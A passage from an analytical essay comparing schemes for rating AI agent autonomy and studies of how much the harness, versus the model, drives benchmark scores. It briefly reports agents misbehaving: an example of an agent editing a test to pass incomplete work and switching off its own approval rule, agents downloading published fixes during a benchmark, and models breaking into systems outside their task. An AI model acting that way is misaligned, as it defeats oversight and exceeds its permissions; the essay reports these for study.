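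Someone who holds the model view can also accept all three steps and reply that they are about granted autonomy. The first step could hardly be false, since the definition contains the word "designed". Capacity for autonomy is different, because adding an approval rule does not change how likely the model is to complete the research in a harness without one. So the argument does not refute the model view of capacity. It does refute the inference from a capable model to an autonomous agent, which people make when they read a high benchmark score as a high level of autonomy.

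The model also affects which levels a developer can choose. She can enforce some levels in code, by removing every way for the agent to ask a question (Level 5) or by having the harness block any action the user has not approved (Level 1). But a Level 3 agent has to consult the user at useful moments about things the user knows, and no setting guarantees that. Feng and colleagues list the timing of consultation as an open question, and suggest that the agent might use its model's reasoning to decide when to consult. They also leave open how a Level 4 agent can reliably recognise a consequential action. If the model is bad at this, an agent designed for Level 4 may behave like a Level 5 agent.

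Another weakness of the example is that the harness must change, even though the model, tools and environment are the same at all five levels. An agent that drafts a plan and waits for edits needs different instructions and a different control loop from one that completes code on request. When discussing certification, Feng and colleagues themselves count prompts among the specifications that define an agent's capabilities. The example therefore shows that autonomy can change while the model stays the same, but not that capability is constant across the five versions.

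### Certificates that cover the model

Feng and colleagues propose using the levels in *autonomy certificates*, digital documents that state the maximum level at which an agent may operate, given its technical specifications (such as its model, prompts and tools) and its operating environment. An outside body, perhaps a government institute, a non-profit or a company, would issue the certificate. The developer would give that body a working copy of the agent and an *autonomy case*, which is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that the agent behaves at a certain level and no higher. The body would run private tests. If the results agreed with the case, it would issue the certificate. Otherwise, it would ask for a revised case or agent.

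A change to the agent's specifications or environment can invalidate the certificate, because it can change how the agent interacts with its user. For example, a new tool that edits a database creates new situations in which the agent may need approval. The developer must then repeat the procedure, though the certifying body could process a minor update quickly.

The model is one of the listed specifications, so replacing it also requires the developer to renew the certificate, even if nothing else changes. The certificate therefore covers a specific combination of model and deployment. This fits poorly with the idea that autonomy is purely a design decision, but it suits the purpose of certification. Certifying that an agent will not exceed Level 3 means certifying that it will keep consulting its user, and the issuing body cannot check that without running the agent with its model.

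Reviewers could also use certificates to decide what to examine. In a Level 5 agent they might concentrate on long-term planning, and in a Level 2 or 3 agent on the components that determine when it asks for help. Certificates could also help people who combine several agents avoid bad mixtures. A group of only Level 1 agents would wait for someone to assign tasks, while a group of only Level 5 agents might communicate so little that nobody could steer or audit it.

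### Least help needed and most freedom given

To assign a level, Feng and colleagues propose an *assisted evaluation*. The evaluator picks a success threshold $T$ and runs the agent on a set of tasks with no help. If it reaches $T$, it is a Level 5 agent. If not, a standby user, who can be a person or another AI, gives it the help typical of Level 4, such as approvals and rejections. If it still fails, the user moves on to the kind of advice that a Level 3 agent receives, and so on down. The evaluator then uses a log of the user's involvement to classify the agent. If $s_k$ is the score with the help typical of level $k$, the procedure roughly amounts to

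$$L = \max\{k : s_k \geq T\}.$$

Here is an example with invented numbers and a threshold of 80%. An agent scores 55% alone, 70% with approvals and 85% with consultation, so the evaluator rates it Level 3. The developer then puts a stronger model in the same harness, and the new agent scores 85% alone. It is now a Level 5 agent, although the developer has made no new decision about the user's role.

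The result also depends on the threshold $T$. At 70% the first agent would have been Level 4, and at 50% it would have been Level 5 from the start. A developer who wanted a particular rating could argue for a different $T$ instead of changing the product.

The essay defines autonomy by how much user involvement the design calls for, but the evaluation measures the least involvement the agent needs to succeed. The two can differ in either direction. If a company leaves the 55% agent to run unsupervised, its design puts it at Level 5 and the evaluation puts it at Level 3. The 85% agent may be told to consult its user at every stage, but if it continues without an answer and still passes, the evaluation rates it Level 5. Feng and colleagues seem to conflate the two ideas, since they also say that an evaluation should measure how much involvement an agent *requests*, which may be more or less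 than it needs.

The design affects the result when the harness enforces it. If every command has to wait for approval, even the strongest model will score zero without a person to give it, and the agent can reach Level 4 at best. An assisted evaluation therefore measures the model and the configuration together.

The procedure also assumes that more help leads to a higher score. Feng and colleagues acknowledge that this assumption can fail, because users may introduce errors into work that is too complex for them to follow. To save money, they would let an evaluator start at whatever level seems likely and move from there. Suppose an agent passes with 85% when it works alone but fails with 75% when its user keeps offering advice. An evaluator who starts at Level 5 will stop there, but one who starts at Level 3 will respond to the failure by adding more help and never find out that the agent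 passes alone.

An assisted evaluation is more useful as a guide to how much autonomy a developer could reasonably claim. She can compare that level with the one she intends to offer, and a gap is a warning.

### Scoring the code without running the model

*Measuring AI agent autonomy*, by Cihon, Stein and colleagues, takes the deployment view almost literally. It scores the *orchestration code*, the part of the harness that passes text between models, tools and people, and leaves out the model itself. Reading code costs less than running an agent, and the agent cannot do damage during the assessment.

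Cihon and colleagues used AutoGen, an open-source framework for building agents, as their test case. They scored applications on five attributes, each at a lower, middle or higher level of autonomy. Two attributes concern impact: what actions the system can take, and how far its environment confines it. The other three concern oversight: whether interactions between agents follow a fixed course, when the system consults a person, and how well a person can see what it is doing. Many of the scores come from individual settings. For example, one AutoGen parameter sets human input to "always", "terminate" or "never", and another determines whether code runs inside a sealed container.

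Three researchers scored ten applications. Eight got the higher score on actions, meaning they could run arbitrary code. Seven had access to both the internet and the machine they ran on, and seven never consulted the user. Letta and Langflow got the higher score on every attribute except observability. GPT-Academic could also run arbitrary code in an unconfined environment, with no limit on how long its agents interacted, but it always consulted a person. A single level cannot represent that combination, which is similar to deployment (b), but a profile of five scores can.

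Most applications kept AutoGen's default settings for human oversight. One exception, Composio, consistently overrode a default so that its agents could run code outside the container. If keeping the defaults is typical, a framework's developers set the autonomy of many products that other people build with it.

The scores are not very precise. Cihon and colleagues report a Fleiss' kappa of 0.64, a measure of agreement that is 1 when raters always agree and 0 when they agree only as often as by chance. Kappa was 0.67 for the course of interactions, but 0.47 for observability and only 0.30 for actions, because developers can add custom tools that are hard to spot in the code. The paper also reports its results inconsistently, since the text says that no application scored low on observability, while the table of scores lists five of the ten as low.

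Feng and colleagues object that code does not show how an agent and its user interact, which determines the user's role. The inspectors encountered this problem themselves when they asked whether an agent that seeks approval only after trying several search tools is more or less autonomous than one that seeks approval after every mouse click. They answer that it may depend on which actions need approval. In some applications, one agent talks to the user while several others work without human input, so knowing from the code that a person is involved may be little help in judging how much that person controls.

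Another limit of the method is that it doesn't involve running a model, so an application gets the same score whether its model can plan a week's work or loses track after three steps. On the strict deployment view, this is how autonomy should be scored, and it is an advantage when comparing what different products permit. But Cihon and colleagues do not claim that their five attributes cover all of autonomy. Their wider taxonomy includes attributes that depend on the model or on conditions during use, such as how specific the agent's goals are, and they leave these to other methods.

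Their idea of autonomy is also broader than that of Feng and colleagues, who would count the range of possible actions as agency. In the online shop, code inspection would score (d) higher than (c) for its environment, while the five user roles put them at about the same level.

### Levels for tasks done without oversight

In *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025) define autonomy as the capacity to act without external direction or control. *Defining AI Agents* has a similar definition. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel adapt their six levels, A.0 to A.5, from the driving levels. At A.0, the system can act only as dictated by its principal, the person or group it acts for. At A.2, it handles a range of tasks while the principal stays ready to take over. At A.3, it does most tasks independently but needs input for critical decisions. At A.4, it can do all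 tasks independently in certain circumstances, and at A.5, it can do every task without oversight.

Each level describes what the system can do and, in most cases, what the principal must do. The two usually correspond in cars, where a driver must watch the road because the car cannot manage alone. With software agents, the principal's role often doesn't match the system's ability. The agent in (b) may be able to do most of the repair independently, which suggests A.3, but its developer is involved at every step, which suggests a lower level.

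Kasirzadeh and Gabriel rate the autonomy of four systems. ChatGPT-3.5 as a plain chatbot gets A.2, Claude 3.5 Sonnet with tool use and the Go-playing program AlphaGo both get A.3, and a Waymo self-driving car gets A.4. AlphaGo chooses its moves without help, but it falls short of a higher level partly because people have to start and end its games and deal with technical problems. Someone could presumably write a program to start the games, which would bring AlphaGo closer to A.4 without making it any better at Go.

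The label "with tool use" shows that they are rating a model in a particular setting. They write that the profile of the same underlying model "may vary hugely" with its environment and the scaffold of tools around it. That remark is about *efficacy*, another of their four dimensions, which combines how much an agent can change its environment with how consequential that environment is. But they add that the whole profile can change with the deployment.

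Their advice on governance makes sense only if the levels measure capacity, meaning what the system could do unsupervised. They recommend periodic review for an A.1 agent and say an A.4 agent may need continuous monitoring, with a means of overriding it. Adding a monitor doesn't change an agent's capacity, but it would lower a level that described the oversight already in place, and so remove the reason for the monitor.

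### Separate scales for capability and permission

Zheng and colleagues at the oil company ExxonMobil avoid this ambiguity by giving every system two ratings. Their A stands for *allowed* autonomy, so their A3 is not the same as Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's A.3.

| Level | Capability (C) | Permission (A) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Recognises patterns or does simple reasoning when called | Performs single tasks when a person calls on it |
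| 2 | Reasons well enough to help people decide | Recommends, while people carry out every action |
| 3 | Plans and uses tools to complete a defined task | Acts under supervision, with approval, reversible steps or other safeguards |
| 4 | Plans and completes open-ended work from a goal | Pursues a goal within fixed limits, without approval for each step |
| 5 | Monitors itself, adapts and can run a whole operation | Runs an operation within policies that people set beforehand |

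Reviewers first rate capability, which sets the highest permission they may consider (A1 for a C1 system, A2 for C2, and so on). They then ask whether the risk is acceptable and, if it isn't, lower the permission until it is. If the risk is too high even at A1, the developers have to redesign the application.

One of the company's deployed systems finds and repairs gaps in a data platform that includes real-time readings from drilling sensors. Zheng and colleagues rate it C4 because it can take a request such as "find and fix data gaps", diagnose the cause and start a repair. They allow it only A3 because an unsupervised repair could corrupt other data that depends on the same platform. They say A2 would also work, with the system recommending repairs and people running them, and the company could switch between A2 and A3 without rating the system's capability again. A second system answers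 engineers' questions about oil and gas wells. They rate it C3 but allow it only to give advice, at A2, because nobody can undo a wrong choice of equipment once the equipment is down a well.

The capability scale separates what a system can do from what the company allows it to do, but it does not separate the model from the harness around it. The "inherent" capability in the first column depends on both. In the data system, each specialised agent is only C3 by itself, and the whole reaches C4 because a supervising agent divides a goal among them. The well system falls short of C4 mainly because its supervisor sends each question to one specialist instead of breaking a goal into parts. The engineers could change that design while keeping the same model.

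As suggested in the first section, we can test any score by changing one part of a deployment. The table shows how each scheme's score would change, judging by the scheme's definitions.

| Scoring | Stronger model, same harness and rules | Same model, approval prompts removed |
|---|---|---|
| Feng and colleagues, by the user's designed role | No change | Rises |
| Feng and colleagues, by assisted evaluation | Can rise | Can rise, if the prompts had blocked unaided runs |
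| Cihon and colleagues, by code | No change | Rises |
| Kasirzadeh and Gabriel | Can rise | Unclear |
| Zheng and colleagues, capability | Can rise | No change |
| Zheng and colleagues, permission | No change, though the ceiling can rise | Rises |

### Whether capability limits permission

Operators can give an agent more permission than the ceiling in the ExxonMobil scheme allows. Zheng and colleagues say that capability constrains which levels of permission are "feasible", but an operator can usually switch off the approval prompts for a weak model as easily as for a strong one. The weak model will then act without supervision and make more mistakes. If capability capped permission, operators could not make the error that Bradshaw and colleagues call over-trust, which is giving a machine more freedom than it can handle.

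The ceiling limits how much autonomy an operator can justify giving an agent. It might seem to follow from the definitions of the levels, since an A4 agent completes open-ended work towards a goal and a C2 agent cannot. But an operator can still give a C2 agent such a goal and leave it to work unsupervised. Morris and colleagues' "unlocking" is a limit of the same kind, because it concerns which ways of working are likely to succeed. So is the level that an assisted evaluation finds.

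Even as a rule about justification, the ceiling is too simple if it applies to general capability. The script that backs up the shop's database every night does no reasoning, so it would be C1 at most. Its ceiling would then be A1, the level at which a system acts only when a person calls on it. But the script has run unattended for three years, and its owner was right to let it, because it performs its one narrow task reliably. Zheng and colleagues seem to accept this in their remark about narrow scopes, paraphrased in the first section, but their table of ceilings includes no such exception.

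A better rule would compare the permission with how reliably the system does the particular task and how much harm a failure would do. It would let the script run alone but keep a C4 agent under supervision while it repairs the drilling data. To apply the rule, a reviewer needs to know the model, the harness and the task, because reliability depends on all three. She also needs to know the agent's permissions and oversight, which determine what it can reach and whether anyone can reverse what it does.

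## How far the harness changes what the same model can do

A reviewer needs to know the harness as well as the model, but how much the harness matters is an empirical question. As defined earlier, $p(m,h,x)$ is the probability that model $m$ completes task $x$ in harness $h$ without help. If this probability barely changed between reasonable harnesses, people could treat it as a property of the model with little error. In 2026, several groups tested this by running the same models in different harnesses, and their conclusions look incompatible at first.

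### Splitting a score into four parts

Wang and colleagues define a harness by the input the model receives, how its actions are carried out and when the run ends. They tested five open-weight models in five harnesses, including Claude Code and Codex, on 107 medical tasks of four kinds. Agents had to calculate clinical scores from a patient's record, find a fact in a history too long for the model to process at once, work through large sets of clinical files, or use a web browser to deal with matters such as an insurance denial. Every model attempted every task three times in every harness, for a total of 8,025 runs.

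For each kind of task, they write the average score of model $m$ in harness $h$ on repetition $\sigma$ as

$$\bar{y}_{mh\sigma} = \mu + \alpha_m + \beta_h + \gamma_{mh} + \varepsilon_{mh\sigma}.$$

Here $\mu$ is the average over all runs. The model effect $\alpha_m$ is the model's average over all harnesses minus $\mu$, and the harness effect $\beta_h$ is the harness's average over all models minus $\mu$. The *interaction* $\gamma_{mh}$ is the pair's average minus those three terms, so it is positive when a harness suits this model better than it suits the others. The last term is the variation between repeated runs of the same pair. Squaring each part and summing over all runs gives its share of the total variation, and the shares add up to 100% because every model ran in every harness equally often.

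Averaged over the four kinds of task, the model accounted for 58% of the variation, the harness for 12%, the interaction between the two for another 12%, and repeated runs for 18%. These shares differed widely between tasks. For questions about long histories, the harness accounted for 25% by itself and 40% together with the interaction. For the clinical files, where agents rarely succeeded, repeated runs accounted for 40%, slightly more than the model's 36%.

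The harness mostly affected whether an agent submitted an answer. Wang and colleagues checked this on the calculations and the long histories, where the same model's answer rate differed by up to 54 percentage points between harnesses. On the questions that a model answered in every harness, its scores usually differed by only 2 to 6 points. The ZeroClaw harness hit the one-hour time limit in 50 of 96 calculation runs with Qwen3.6-35B-A3B.

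### Evidence for large effects

*Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) argues that when models of similar ability attempt long tasks, the harness often explains more of the variation in scores than the model does. For example, on SWE-bench Pro, a benchmark of software engineering tasks, Claude Opus 4.5 scored 45.9% in a standard harness called SEAL and 55.4% in Claude Code. That gap of 9.5 points is larger than the 4.9 points between the highest and lowest of the six leading models in SEAL. These figures come from a leaderboard published by a vendor, Morph, and Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that public comparisons cannot isolate which parts of a harness make the difference.

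They therefore ran their own experiment on 100 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a set of real bugs in open-source Python projects. Their minimal harness neither compressed long histories nor retried failed tool calls. The improved harness did both, and the full harness also checked its output, detected repeated actions and could return to an earlier state. The table gives the percentage of tasks solved, averaged over two runs.

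| Model | Minimal harness | Improved harness | Full harness |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.1 | 52.5 | 56.5 | 65.5 |
| GPT-5.4 | 55.0 | 58.5 | 63.5 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 52.0 | 59.0 | 60.5 |

On average, the variance in scores between harnesses was 7.8 times the variance between models. Splitting the variance in these nine averages as Wang and colleagues did gives about 3% for the model, 88% for the harness and 9% for the interaction between the two. Repeated runs have no share because the scores are already averaged over them.

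The design favours this result. Zhang and colleagues chose three models that were nearly tied on a coding leaderboard, which left little variation for the model to explain, and they built harnesses that ranged from bare to elaborate. The choice of models is legitimate because their claim covers only models of similar ability, but the 88% applies to this grid of models and harnesses. They also count six cases, out of a possible nine, in which two models swap ranks when the harness changes, but three of the six depend on a gap of half a point, or one attempt in 200.

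The gap is much larger on ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of unfamiliar puzzle games that come without instructions. In September 2026, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reported a best score for the model of 62.7% in one harness and 99.9% in another. Those two runs used different settings for how much the model reasons before it acts, but the gap remains when the setting is the same. At the "max" setting, the model scored 62.7% in the first harness and 98.6% in the second, and at "high" it scored 54.8% and 99.9%. Even with reasoning effort set to "none", it scored 96.7% in the second harness.

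The lower scores come from ARC Prize's Standard harness, in which the model carries forward only the notes it chooses to write. The Provider Adapter harness also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests and summarises long conversations (compaction). OpenAI had found a similar effect with an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, reported in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026). The official harness at that time discarded the model's hidden reasoning after every move and dropped the oldest messages once the conversation passed 175,000 characters. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and turned on compaction, the score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%. OpenAI trains its models with their earlier reasoning in view, so the conditions in the official harness differed from those in training. OpenAI has an interest in higher scores, but in ARC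 Prize's tests Astra also scored higher with the Provider Adapter harness.

The press often compared Astra's 99.9% with 7.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that the 7.8% came from the Standard harness, and acknowledges that TNW's own launch coverage made the same comparison. Within the Standard harness, switching from Sol to Astra added about 55 points. Moving Astra to the other harness at the same reasoning setting added 36, and could not have added much more because the scale ends at 100%. Both effects are very large, so the improvement can't be attributed to the model or the harness alone.

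### Swapping the harness or running it again

An agent that attempts the same task twice may succeed only once, so two harnesses can get different scores by chance. Liu and Han (2026), in *What Does a Harness Buy?*, note that scores from ten runs of one unchanged agent on SWE-bench Verified had differed by up to 6 points, while most comparisons of harnesses used only one run for each combination of model and harness. They used repeated runs as the standard of comparison. They ran seven models in Claude Code, in the open-source OpenCode and in mini-SWE-agent, a minimal harness whose only tool is a command line.

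On the 45 hardest tasks of SWE-bench Verified, running the same agent again changed the outcome of 13% of tasks at the median. Swapping the harness also changed 13%, and swapping the model changed 26%. After a harness swap, the agent edited nearly the same files as after a plain rerun. Liu and Han also checked whether each harness reliably solved particular tasks that another failed. For two of the models, they took the tasks that only one of a pair of harnesses solved in each of two runs. The same harness solved five of these tasks both times, and the other harness solved the remaining seven the second time, about what chance would give.

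Equal rates of change do not prove that the harness has no effect. Liu and Han calculate that a comparison on 45 tasks would miss a real difference of 13 points about half the time. Their stronger evidence comes from four models on the other 447 tasks, where they could detect a difference of about 5 points four times in five. Claude Code and mini-SWE-agent differed there by 0.2 points on average, with a 90% interval from −0.9 to 1.2, even though Claude Code sends the model 16,600 tokens (word fragments) of instructions and tool descriptions at every step and mini-SWE-agent sends 800. With the model GLM-5.3-Flash, the most expensive harness cost three to four times as much as the cheapest and brought no detectable gain in success.

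OpenCode was an exception, trailing the other two harnesses by 8 to 9 points with Qwen3.8-27B on the larger set. The likely reason is a limit on the length of a single response. When the model reached the limit, Claude Code prompted it to continue, but OpenCode did not, and 33 of the 34 OpenCode attempts that ended this way failed. With DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, OpenCode led mini-SWE-agent by 14 points on the 45 hard tasks, but the two were less than 2 points apart on the larger set. Liu and Han present OpenCode's deficit with Qwen and its 14-point lead with DeepSeek as a reversal between models, but the two results come from different task sets.

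### Better models in the same harness

*From Question Answering to Task Completion* (Guo, Hao and colleagues, 2026) collects published results that allow comparisons between models in the same harness and between harnesses running the same model. When the harness stays the same, newer models score much higher. On SWE-bench Verified, mini-SWE-agent solved 52.8% of tasks with Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 76.8% with Claude Opus 4.5. On Terminal-Bench 2.0, which consists of command-line tasks, Codex's score rose from 49.6% with GPT-5 to 62.9% with GPT-5.2 and 82.2% with GPT-5.5.

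In the same survey, scores for the same model varied widely between harnesses. Among the twenty models with Terminal-Bench results in at least three harnesses, the median gap between a model's best and worst result was 13.6 points. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 76.4% in a harness called Meta-Harness but 58.0% in Claude Code, the lowest of its listed results. Claude Code had been the better of two harnesses for its predecessor, Opus 4.5, on a different benchmark, SWE-bench Pro.

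Most of these comparisons are uncontrolled. Guo and colleagues warn that the published results differ in model versions, reasoning settings and numbers of retries, and that some companies do not disclose their harnesses. The 76.8% for Opus 4.5 came from a run with extended reasoning, and the same source gives 74.4% at a medium setting. The survey also reports a spread of 73.2% to 77.6% between harnesses for "Claude Opus 4 / 4.5", but the lowest score is from Opus 4 and the others are from Opus 4.5, so part of the spread comes from the models. Gaps between the best and worst results also grow with the number of entries, even if the entries differ only by luck.

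### Why the results differ

The controlled studies disagree less than their conclusions suggest, because they compared different things.

| Study | Models | Harnesses | Larger effect on scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | Five open-weight models of varied ability | Five released products | Model |
| Zhang and colleagues | Three with nearly equal scores | Three built to range from bare to elaborate | Harness |
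| Liu and Han | Seven, from weak to very strong | Three released harnesses | Model |

The share of variation attributed to the model or the harness depends on which models and harnesses the researchers test. If Zhang and colleagues had added a much weaker model, the model's share would have risen, even with the same harnesses. Their result therefore roughly applies to someone choosing among this month's three best models, but not to someone asking what several years of progress have changed.

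The harness's effect also depends on the benchmark. In a game whose rules the player has to discover, a harness that discards earlier reasoning removes what the model needs, but a model can fix many software faults within one uninterrupted conversation. Wang and colleagues tested this by switching off features of their own harness one at a time. Without summaries of old messages, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B's score fell from 0.44 to about 0.05 on the browser tasks, where its history outgrew the space available. The same change made almost no difference on the calculations.

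Very small models seem to depend most on the harness. *Mingbird* (Wang and Huang, 2026) presents a harness for models that run on a home computer. One model of about two billion parameters scored 0.821 out of 1 in Mingbird and 0.271 in the best of three other harnesses. It mostly gave up in those three, ending 53 of its 54 runs within two minutes although it had at least ninety. Mingbird doesn't let a run end as finished until it has checked the files. Wang and Huang were testing their own harness, which may have made the results look better. But they also switched off five of its six completion checks on tasks not used in designing it, and the average score fell by 0.152.

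A harness therefore seems to matter most when it lacks something the model needs, such as access to its earlier reasoning, room to finish a response or a reminder that the work is incomplete. When every harness provides these things, the differences are often small. Claude Opus 5.5, for example, passed 36 to 38 of Liu and Han's 45 hard tasks whichever harness it used. Extra features can still help a capable model, though. GLM-5.1 scored 9 points higher with Zhang and colleagues' full harness than with their improved one.

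### What an interaction rules out

It would be convenient if capacity were a model score plus a harness score. A buyer could then look up both numbers and add them, and a rating for the model would hold in every harness after a known correction. In Wang and colleagues' equation, this means that $\gamma_{mh}$ is zero for every pair. The difference between two harnesses would then be

$$(\mu + \alpha_m + \beta_1) - (\mu + \alpha_m + \beta_2) = \beta_1 - \beta_2,$$

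which does not contain the model, so every model would gain or lose the same amount by switching.

Liu and Han's results contradict this. On the larger set of tasks, switching from mini-SWE-agent to OpenCode changed the score by −9.2 points for Qwen3.8-27B, −4.7 for Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, +0.3 for Claude Opus 5.5 and +1.8 for DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash. The change differed significantly across the four models ($p < 0.001$). Wang and colleagues found a similar pattern when they removed a single feature, the tool for keeping a plan. GPT-OSS-120B's score on the browser tasks fell from 0.18 to about zero, while Qwen3.6-35B-A3B's stayed at 0.44.

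Some interactions between harness and model exist only because of the scale used to measure performance. A harness that prevents half of all failures adds more points to a weak model's score than to a strong one's, but it reduces both failure rates by the same ratio. If one harness is better for one model and worse for another, however, no rescaling that preserves the order of scores can remove the interaction. The evidence for such reversals is weaker than the evidence that harness and model effects don't simply add. DeepSeek's 1.8-point difference is not significant after Liu and Han correct for multiple comparisons. Wang and colleagues found that the top-scoring harness differed between models, but only 2 of the 20 leads were clearly larger than the uncertainty from the choice of tasks.

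Training is one source of interactions between model and harness. Liu and Han cite a study in which models fine-tuned on records from one harness lost as much as 29 points when moved to another. How well a model fits a harness can therefore depend on the model's weights, although the fit can be observed only when the two run together.

Model ratings can still be useful. Qwen3.6-35B-A3B passed between 10 and 15 of the 45 hard tasks, so none of the three harnesses brought it close to Opus 5.5. A range of scores across several named harnesses can distinguish two models even when no single score describes either. The range covers only the harnesses people have tried, and a better one may appear later, which matters for risk ratings.

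### Time horizons and the harness behind them

The best-known measure of how much AI systems can do alone is the *time horizon*, from METR, an organisation that tests AI models. It is the length of task that a system completes with a 50% success rate, measured by how long the task would take a skilled person. METR reports a time horizon for each model, but the paper that introduced the method, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), describes the systems tested as agents made up of a model and a harness.

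*You're gonna need a bigger boat (benchmark), METR*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that METR's harness is almost certainly worse than Claude Code or Codex, so its chart misses the progress those products have brought. METR had already tried both, and its *Measuring time horizon using Claude Code and Codex* (2026) repeats the comparison with newer versions. METR usually uses two general harnesses, ReAct and Triframe. ReAct is a simple loop in which the agent acts, sees the result and acts again. In Triframe, one copy of the model gives advice, several propose actions and several more rate the proposals, and the harness carries out only the highest-rated one.

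METR ran Claude Opus 4.5 in ReAct and in Claude Code, and GPT-5 in Triframe and in Codex. It then repeatedly resampled the results to see how stable the differences were. Claude Code beat ReAct in 50.7% of the samples, which is close to chance. Codex beat Triframe in only 14.5%, which favors Triframe, METR's own harness, but the difference is not statistically significant. METR also gave Opus 4.5 in Claude Code four times as many tokens, in case the token limit had held it back, and its time horizon barely changed.

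This answers the objection for these two models, but it does not show that the harnesses are equal. The uncertainty in time horizons is large, as conceded in a reply under *You're gonna need a bigger boat*, so a moderate difference could go unnoticed. METR concludes only that the choice of harness makes no huge difference. It also mentions preliminary results in which Opus 4.5 did better with ReAct and GPT-5 with Triframe, which would be another interaction between model and harness. Using one harness for both models could have favoured one of them.

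METR suggests that one reason the commercial products did not win is that people mostly use them interactively and check the agent's work, whereas nobody helps during METR's tasks. GPT-5 in Codex often ended its run with a report to a nonexistent user, offering for instance to save its changes "if you want".

### Proposals to disclose the harness

Zhang and colleagues propose that every benchmark result come with a *Harness Card*, which lists the tools, the handling of long histories, the rules for retrying, the checks on output and the points where a person must approve. For comparisons between models, they want either the same harness for every model or a grid of at least two models and two harnesses. Liu and Han would add a rerun of the same configuration. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard* already does some of this by distinguishing results in the Standard harness from those in the Provider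 Adapter.

Gertler, Novelli and Floridi (2026), in *Towards Portable Specification of the Agent Harness*, want a versioned record of the harness with eight components, partly because Claude Opus 4.5 scored 2% in OpenCode and 12% in the code editor Cursor on a benchmark of mobile software. The benchmark had only 50 tasks, so this sixfold difference is one success against six, and they concede that the two runs may not have used equal computing power. Their case for recording permissions separately from the sandbox is stronger, because each can fail while the other works. An agent can delete files without the required approval while the sandbox is intact, and approval rules can't contain a program that has escaped the sandbox.

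They also want the record to cover changes during a run, since some agents can now edit their own harness. In their example, an agent changes a test so that it accepts incomplete work, gives a new tool permission to write files, and then switches off the approval rule for that tool. A card filled in before the run would be out of date by the end.

### What success rates leave out

All these experiments measure how often an agent succeeds, which is evidence of its capacity for autonomy but not of how much autonomy anyone grants it. METR's agents work without human input because the test is set up that way, and the developer of the online shop can't tell from a long time horizon whether to let an agent publish changes at night. An assisted evaluation would at least record how much help the agent needed.

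Permissions can still affect a success rate. In Liu and Han's early runs, the agents had web access, and those using DeepSeek and Qwen models downloaded the published repair from GitHub in 71% of their attempts. With that one permission, the benchmark tested whether an agent could find the answer rather than work it out. Liu and Han discarded those runs and cut off the network.

A success rate also doesn't show what an agent does with the freedom it has. GPT-5's habit of offering further work to an absent user has no direct effect on its score, but with a real user it could determine how often the agent hands back control. Gertler and colleagues mention an OpenAI test that measured behaviour instead of success. In preliminary experiments, OpenAI found that its models' tendency to break into systems outside their task could fall by a factor of more than 100 when they ran with a production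 harness and system prompt instead of the company's research setup. OpenAI was reporting on its own models, and the result applies only to that evaluation.

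## How much independence agents exercise in use

Measuring how much agents do alone in use requires records of that use. Anthropic examined such records in its February 2026 study, *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice*.

### What Anthropic measured

The study draws on two sources. One is Claude Code, where Anthropic can follow whole sessions because it owns the product. The other is Anthropic's public API, through which thousands of customers call Claude from their own software. In the API data, Anthropic analysed individual *tool calls*, the model's requests to run a command, query a database or send a message.

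The main measure of independence in Claude Code is the length of a turn, which runs from when the agent starts work until it finishes, asks a question or the user interrupts it. The median turn lasted about 45 seconds and hardly changed over several months, but the longest turns grew. The 99.9th percentile, which only one turn in a thousand exceeds, rose from under 25 minutes in late September 2025 to over 45 minutes in early January 2026.

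Anthropic calls turn length an imperfect proxy for autonomy. Turn length also depends on speed, and Anthropic had just released a fast mode in which Claude Opus 4.6 writes 2.5 times as quickly. A developer who switches it on gets the same work with the same amount of help in shorter turns, so her agent appears less autonomous by this measure. A slow test suite lengthens turns and makes the agent appear more autonomous.

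### Whether new models explain the rise

The longest turns grew smoothly longer across model releases. Anthropic argues that if autonomy depended only on a model's capabilities, their length should jump with each better model. Since it did not, other factors must contribute, and Anthropic suggests users' growing trust, more ambitious tasks and product improvements.

This supports the claim that capability alone does not explain the rise, but does not show how much of it capability does explain. The curve is a seven-day average across all users of the product, and people need time to switch to a new model and learn what they can leave to it, so a sudden gain in capability could appear as a gradual rise. Figures from Anthropic's staff also suggest that better models or a better harness played a part. From August to December, the success rate on their hardest tasks doubled, while human interventions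 fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session. Growing trust alone would explain the drop in interventions but not the higher success rate.

After mid-January the longest turns became somewhat shorter. Anthropic guesses that newcomers changed the mix of users, since the number of users doubled between January and mid-February, and that people returned from holiday projects to narrower tasks at work. The models presumably hadn't got worse, so the decline fits the view that users and tasks affect how long turns last. But it also weakens the explanation based on trust. If a change in who uses the product can shorten the longest turns within weeks, a similar change could have lengthened them in the autumn without anyone trusting the agent more. The newsletter Latent Space read the same chart as showing a rebound when Opus 4.6 came out. Anthropic would expect such a jump if capability determined the length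 of turns, but one release and a few days of data are too little evidence to settle the question.

A follow-up, Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026), provides better evidence that the user matters. It covers about 400,000 Claude Code sessions from October 2025 to April 2026. A prompt from someone whom Claude rated a novice at the task led to about five actions, and a prompt from an expert led to about twelve. Much of that gap came from other differences between the sessions. After controlling for the model family, the kind and value of the task, the month and the user's occupation, the researchers found 9% more actions for each step on a five-point scale of expertise, or roughly 40% more from bottom to top. However, Claude judged expertise partly by how precisely people phrased their instructions, and a precise instruction might lead to more actions whoever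 writes it.

In the follow-up, users made about 70% of the decisions about what to do but only 20% of the decisions about how to do it, so the agents' independence was mostly what Miehling and colleagues call autonomy in means. The share of sessions spent fixing broken code also fell from 33% to 19%, so a trend over these months reflects changes in both the agent and the work.

Both sets of Claude Code figures cover only interactive sessions. According to the follow-up, the non-interactive use it leaves out is a substantial share of activity. The curve would therefore omit an agent that a timer starts at midnight with nobody at the keyboard, even though that agent is the closest match to deployment (d) of the online shop.

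### The comparison with METR's figures

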